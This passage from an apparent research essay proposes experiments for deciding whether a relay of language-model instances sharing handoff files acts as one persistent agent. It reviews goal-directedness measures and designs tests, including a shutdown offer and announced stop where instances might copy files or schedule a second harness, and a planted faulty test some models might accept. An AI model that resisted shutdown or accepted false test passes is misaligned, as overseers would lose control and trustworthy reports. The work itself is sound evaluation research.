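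The firm's relay allows a similar experiment. In the original project, instance 9 needs full invoice dates at step 85 to match payments to invoices. In a changed version, the new system matches them by reference number, so converting the dates carefully takes twice as long and has no benefit. Neither version's brief mentions dates, but a manual in the files explains how the matching works. The developer runs both versions many times and compares how instance 4 converts the dates.

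If instance 4 reads the manual and usually chooses the careful conversion only when the dates matter, then it is itself an agent by this definition, and its objective horizon extends 45 steps past its end. But it might instead convert the dates carefully in both versions. If instance 9 then discovers that nothing uses them and leaves a note, and a later instance converts the next batch the quick way, the adaptation took at least two instances and a note, so the smallest system that adapted is the relay with its files.

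If nothing changes until an engineer rewrites the harness, the system that adapts includes the engineer. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. If heaters cooled rooms, an existing thermostat would still switch them on in the cold, but its designers would have built it differently.

Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed after training. An instance's weights are fixed too, but it can read about a change and act on it, so it may pass a test that a simpler trained system would fail.

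The method can also distinguish what a system values for its own sake from what it only uses. The mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so its position was only a means to the cheese. To test whether instance 4 values the pass mark itself, the developer could make every later step ignore the mark, explain this in the files, and then change what the test accepts. If instance 4 still reshapes its work to suit the test, it was pursuing the mark for its own sake.

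Counting agents is harder. When Kenton and colleagues considered a human and a robot with a shared objective, their method assigned every decision to a single agent, which they regard as a mistake. It would do the same with ten instances that all aim at the completed move. If each instance aimed only at getting its own part accepted, the method would identify separate agents. So it can help settle whether Drexler's argument about combining utilities applies to a relay, but it can't distinguish one agent from ten with the same goal.

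### Weighing an agent against a device

Real results will be less clear-cut than these. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to weigh them. They describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues and how reliably it pursues it. If an observer considers the two equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

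where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. It compared two descriptions of the triangle, as a device that reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, or as an agent heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was much more likely. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by over 900 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still looked like an agent, because a device would rarely have taken such a difficult route.

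Now suppose the firm's relay meets ten obstacles and recovers from eight. An agent description gives each recovery a probability of 0.8, and a device description, in which the instances follow a fixed routine, gives it 0.3. If the obstacles are independent, the odds in favour of the agent are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{2} \approx 209$$

or a probability of about 99.5% if the two started out equal.

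This is strong evidence against a fixed routine, but it doesn't address the most serious alternative to a single agent, which is ten separate instances that each read the same brief and try to get the project back on course. If both explanations give the relay a 0.8 probability of recovering from each obstacle, they predict the same record, and the odds between them stay at 1 to 1 however many obstacles the relay overcomes. To tell them apart, the developer needs situations in which a lasting agent and a series of instances following a brief would act differently.

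The result also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing it as a device explained this path better than describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for an occasional change of goal, the agent description fit far better than the device description. Likewise, if a relay drifted to a new goal at a handoff, it could look like a device to an observer who assumed one goal throughout.

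### How strongly behaviour points to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it picks at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid \text{pa}_D) - \log\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

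Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options, and $\text{pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it. The policies $\pi'$ pursue the goal $U$ with varying degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on, its score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

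The same figures apply to the invoice dates. Suppose half the runs need full dates at step 85 and half don't. If instance 4 chooses the conversion that suits step 85 in 80% of runs, it scores 0.19 for that goal. If it converts every date carefully regardless of need, it scores zero, because its choice is right only half the time. The score can therefore be used to distinguish a goal from a habit of careful work. Developers may have given a model such a habit simply by selecting the version whose relays finish best.

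MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the system must be at least as directed at tomorrow's outcome as at next week's. Instance 4 affects step 85 only through the files it leaves at step 40. A high score for the state of those files could therefore reflect either a short horizon or a long one, so the developer has to measure the score for step 85 separately.

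Scores for a relay and a single instance aren't directly comparable. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten instances could outscore one just by making more choices. The developer should therefore compare each score with its own maximum. Easy goals also produce lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policies scored lower for reaching it, because more policies would reach it by accident.

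The measure works only for goals that someone thinks to test. A relay that pursued only pass marks might get a low score if the developer measured only the quality of the records. A developer also couldn't calculate the score from old logs, because it requires running different policies in the same environment. The published experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may become impractical for larger systems.

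### Looking inside an instance

Behaviour can also mislead. An instance may fail because the task is too hard for it, or do good work because that happens to serve some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined tests of behaviour with *probes*, small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity.

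In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way through grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of a particular grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

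When the grid had no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A relay's files can contain similar leftovers, such as an unfinished task that no longer serves any purpose. A developer could plant such a task and count how many instances work on it. Each instance that does would be evidence that the task list directs the work even when the brief gives no reason for the task.

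The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The activity contained more of the longer plan before the model reasoned in words, and was mainly about the next move afterwards. A developer who wants to know whether instance 4 takes account of step 85 should therefore probe it both before and after it reasons, since a plan may be harder to find just before the instance acts.

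Finding step 85 in an instance's activity wouldn't prove the instance aims at it, because converting invoices may require understanding the whole project. The probe would be more useful in the experiment with the two versions of payment matching. If instances choose the careful conversion when the probe indicates they believe the dates matter, and the quick one when it doesn't, the belief is probably guiding the choice. To confirm that, the developer would have to alter the activity directly and see whether the choice changes.

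### Measures of groups and of identity

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asks when a set of models is more than a collection of individuals. Groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1 had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know the size of their group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they did better by taking different roles.

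Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several sources provide together and none provides alone. If one file in the relay lists customers by code and another explains the codes, it takes both to find out who owes what. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$, the total information divides into

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

where Red is information both sources give, $\text{Un}_1$ and $\text{Un}_2$ are what only one of them gives, and Syn is the synergy. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's present error $V_t$ predicts its next error with how well the members' separate guesses $X_{k,t}$ predict it:

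$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive score indicates synergy. Over 600 experiments, the pooled results were positive for every prompt. But only about 3.5% of individual experiments were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the finding depends on the pooling. When the prompt gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents' guesses also predicted the group's next error much better. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between prompts.

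The test would suit a relay badly because it compares agents that act at the same time, whereas the firm's instances act in turn. It also gives a lower score when agents carry the same information. Suppose ten copies each carry the same one bit of information about what the group will do next, and the group as a whole carries that bit too. The score is then $1 - 10 = -9$, although the copies may share exactly the same purpose. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, make the general point that cloned or synchronised parts can give only redundant information. Riedl also notes that synergy arises in very simple systems, so it isn't the same thing as a goal.

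A developer could make better use of the idea by treating the brief and the carried state as the two sources and the next instance's work as the outcome. A high unique share for either source would mean that the instance follows that source whatever the other contains. Synergy would mean that predicting the work requires both. To estimate these shares, the developer needs runs in which the brief and the carried state vary independently, which never happens in an ordinary project.

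Identity tests measure whether a restarted agent is still recognisably the same one, which is a separate question from where the goal lies. In their first experiments with *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett found that the agent often scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency, persistence and recovery when nothing directly challenged these properties. It scored zero for identifiability every time, because it failed to state its assigned name and role reliably. These scores are a poor guide to goals, because an instance's ability to state its name and role may not predict whether it will move the records.

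A test based on behaviour would be more useful. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), the position paper that sets out the four identity conditions, suggests that an observer should in theory be able to recognise a persisting agent across restarts by what it does. The developer could run two relays on the same model and ask a judge to match each new instance to its relay from its actions alone. If the judge succeeds only while the notes are in place, the notes make the relay distinct.

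None of these papers reports applying its measure to a relay. Most of the experiments involve grid worlds, single agents or groups that act in parallel. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible grids partly so that memory wouldn't affect the results, but a handoff tests memory. The identity benchmarks come closest. *Identity Is More Than Recall* tests installed agents whose identity has to survive a fresh conversation, and whose standing terms people can update or roll back. But an agent could keep its role across conversations and still fail to finish a project.

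### Swapping the brief, the files and the model

In an ordinary relay, the brief, the files and the model's own tendencies all lead to the same work, so a lasting agent behaves just like a series of instances that each follow what they read. To tell the two apart, an experiment must set up a case where the brief, the files and the model's tendencies would lead to different work.

The developer starts two projects on copies of the firm's records. One project's brief is to move every record to the new system, and the other's is to keep the old system and report on the quality of its records. Each project runs normally for five instances. At step 50 the developer saves both sets of files, then pairs each set with each brief and each of two different models, which gives eight combinations. The developer runs each combination ten times, for three more instances each time. Graders who don't know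 which combination they are looking at record how much of the new work serves the migration. They don't count work that earlier instances did, since a later instance might preserve it out of caution.

Suppose one of the models produced these results:

| Share of new work serving the migration | Migration files | Report files |
|---|---|---|
| Migration brief | 95% | 80% |
| Report brief | 60% | 5% |

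Changing the brief moves the share by 55 percentage points, averaged over both sets of files, while changing the files moves it by 35 on average. The brief would have more influence, but a half-finished migration would be much harder to redirect than a half-finished report. Menon and colleagues tested only one of these mismatches, by rewriting a simulated fund manager's brief and leaving its history in place.

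An instance might also assume that a mismatch between the brief and the old files is a mistake. In half the runs, the brief should therefore say that the managers have changed their minds. If that statement makes the instances switch, the old files were confusing them more than making them resist the change.

The files contain facts as well as aims, so the developer also needs a version that keeps the code, test results and technical findings but omits the task list and any statement of purpose. If instances under the report brief stop migrating, they were doing it because of the written aims. If they continue, seeing a half-built system is probably enough to make them try to finish it.

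To check for goals in the weights, the developer could change the model and plant a faulty test in both projects, one that passes an item that doesn't work. If one model accepts these false passes under either brief and the other repairs the test, the tendency comes from the model. Each model should first do a similar job from a clean start, because a weaker model might not notice the fault.

### Removing the notes

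Deleting the notes shows whether a purpose passed between instances or arose again in each one. This works only for a purpose the brief doesn't mention. Suppose instance 6 finds that the new system has limited space for old records, and has to judge why the firm wants them. In trials from a clean start, 70% of instances assume the firm wants them for legal reasons and 30% for customer service. Instance 8 later has to choose between keeping old contracts and old complaints, a choice the notes don't mention.

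If instance 6 assumed legal reasons and instance 8 keeps the contracts, the developer learns little, because most instances would have done so anyway. The less common assumption is much more informative. Suppose an instance that inherits a purpose follows it 95% of the time. Five separate runs in which instance 8 agrees with instance 6 would then favour inheritance over independent guessing by

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.7}\right)^{5}\approx 5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left(\frac{0.95}{0.3}\right)^{5}\approx 318$$

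depending on whether instance 6 made the common assumption or the uncommon one. The developer then repeats the uncommon case with instance 6's notes deleted. If instance 8 goes back to keeping complaints in only about 30% of runs, the notes carried the purpose. If it still keeps them nearly every time, something else did, perhaps the way instance 6 organised the files.

This is the best test of whether the relay has a goal beyond the one in its brief, but instance 8 might still follow the notes as it would any instruction. To check, the developer could add a good reason to reconsider, such as an email showing that the firm has just been sued, and see how readily the instance changes course. An intention in Bratman's sense should survive small distractions but give way to a strong reason like this one.

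### An offer to stop

At step 60, the harness sends the current instance a message saying that it may stop and that stopping won't count as a failure. In one version, only this instance ends, and a new one continues the project. In the other, the whole relay ends with 40 steps undone. An instance that wanted to keep itself running would try to avoid both. One that aims to finish the project has a reason to decline only the second, and one that provides a bounded service should accept either.

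The developer has to offer the instance the chance to stop rather than order it to, because an order would mainly test obedience. A refusal could also come from a trained habit of finishing things, so the developer should repeat the offer in a project whose remaining steps have become pointless. An instance that insists on finishing those steps too is probably following a habit.

The developer can test whether the relay plans ahead by announcing at step 55, in some runs, that the harness will end the relay at step 60. The developer then watches for copied files, a second harness scheduled to start later, or a request for more time, which would be the acceptable way to pursue the same end. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a person can override an agent's decisions, and find that an agent planning well would usually take the override into account. If the relay prepares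 for a stop that would work, but not for one described as broken in the files, it is responding to what the stop would do. The test should run in a closed environment where a second harness could do no harm.

Instances may suspect a test and behave better than usual. Realistic files and messages would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The compiler project averaged about $10 a session, so the 240 sessions in the swap experiment would cost around $2,400, which is modest by the standards of AI research. If a result has a probability of 0.8 under one explanation and 0.3 under another, about nine independent trials are enough on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. But ten runs from the same saved files are not ten independent projects, so a convincing study would need several kinds of work.

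### What each view predicts

The table lists the results that best fit each explanation. The first explanation is closest to Drexler's view. Soares could count the second or the third as wanting, since his definition depends only on the outcome a system keeps reaching. The last is the simplest form of Critch's robust process.

| Test | Each instance serves its own part | Each instance adopts the brief's goal | One agent persists through the files | A process runs without a planner |
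|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dates stop mattering at step 85 | Instance 4 doesn't adapt | Instance 4 adapts if it can find out | Instance 4 adapts, or a later instance does through notes | Work changes only when the tests or task list do |
| Brief and files conflict | Does whichever task comes next | Follows the brief | Continues the files' project | Follows the task list |
| Files keep facts but lose aims | Does what the brief requests | Rebuilds the goal from the brief | Loses any aim missing from the brief | Stalls without a list |
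| Another model takes over | Same tasks, different habits | Same goal | Same goal, including aims found only in notes | Continues if the model follows the list |
| Notes on an uncommon purpose deleted | No effect beyond the current task | Returns to the model's usual guess | Loses the purpose | No effect if the list remains |
| Offer to end the whole relay | Accepts | May decline | May decline | Instance accepts, and the harness may restart it |
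| Notice of a stop at step 60 | No preparation | May prepare | May prepare and warn later instances | No preparation |

A conflict between the brief and the files can distinguish instances that adopt the brief's goal from a single agent, but the offer to stop can't, because the instances and the single agent both have a reason to finish. A relay may also fit one column early in a project and another later, as the files grow and the brief becomes a smaller part of what each instance reads.

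If Perrier and Bennett are right to doubt stability, the results should instead vary widely when nothing important has changed. The developer can check this by rewording each brief without changing its meaning. If the rewording changes the results as much as swapping the brief does, none of the four columns describes the relay well.

### What would remain a choice of description

If every result fits instances that adopt the brief's goal, one observer might still call the relay ten agents with a shared goal and another might call it one agent that acts in ten stages. They would agree on what the relay would do if someone edited the brief, deleted the notes or announced a shutdown. No further swap could settle which observer is right, but a developer could decide what to restrict without knowing.

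Kenton and colleagues give a precise example of such a choice. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic tries to predict rewards, and the actor picks the actions the critic rates most highly. A detailed model of the system contains two agents with different objectives, a coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward, and both models are accurate. Someone who includes the engineers in the system, as with the thermostat, also chooses where to draw the boundary. None of the test results would be evidence for or against Fenoglio's claim about social standing.

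The choice of description can still lead to mistakes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a plausible model of the same actor-critic system that treats only the critic as an agent. An analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its reward. A developer could make a similar mistake by examining the firm's instances one at a time, finding that each aims only to satisfy the next, and concluding that nothing in the relay works towards step 100.
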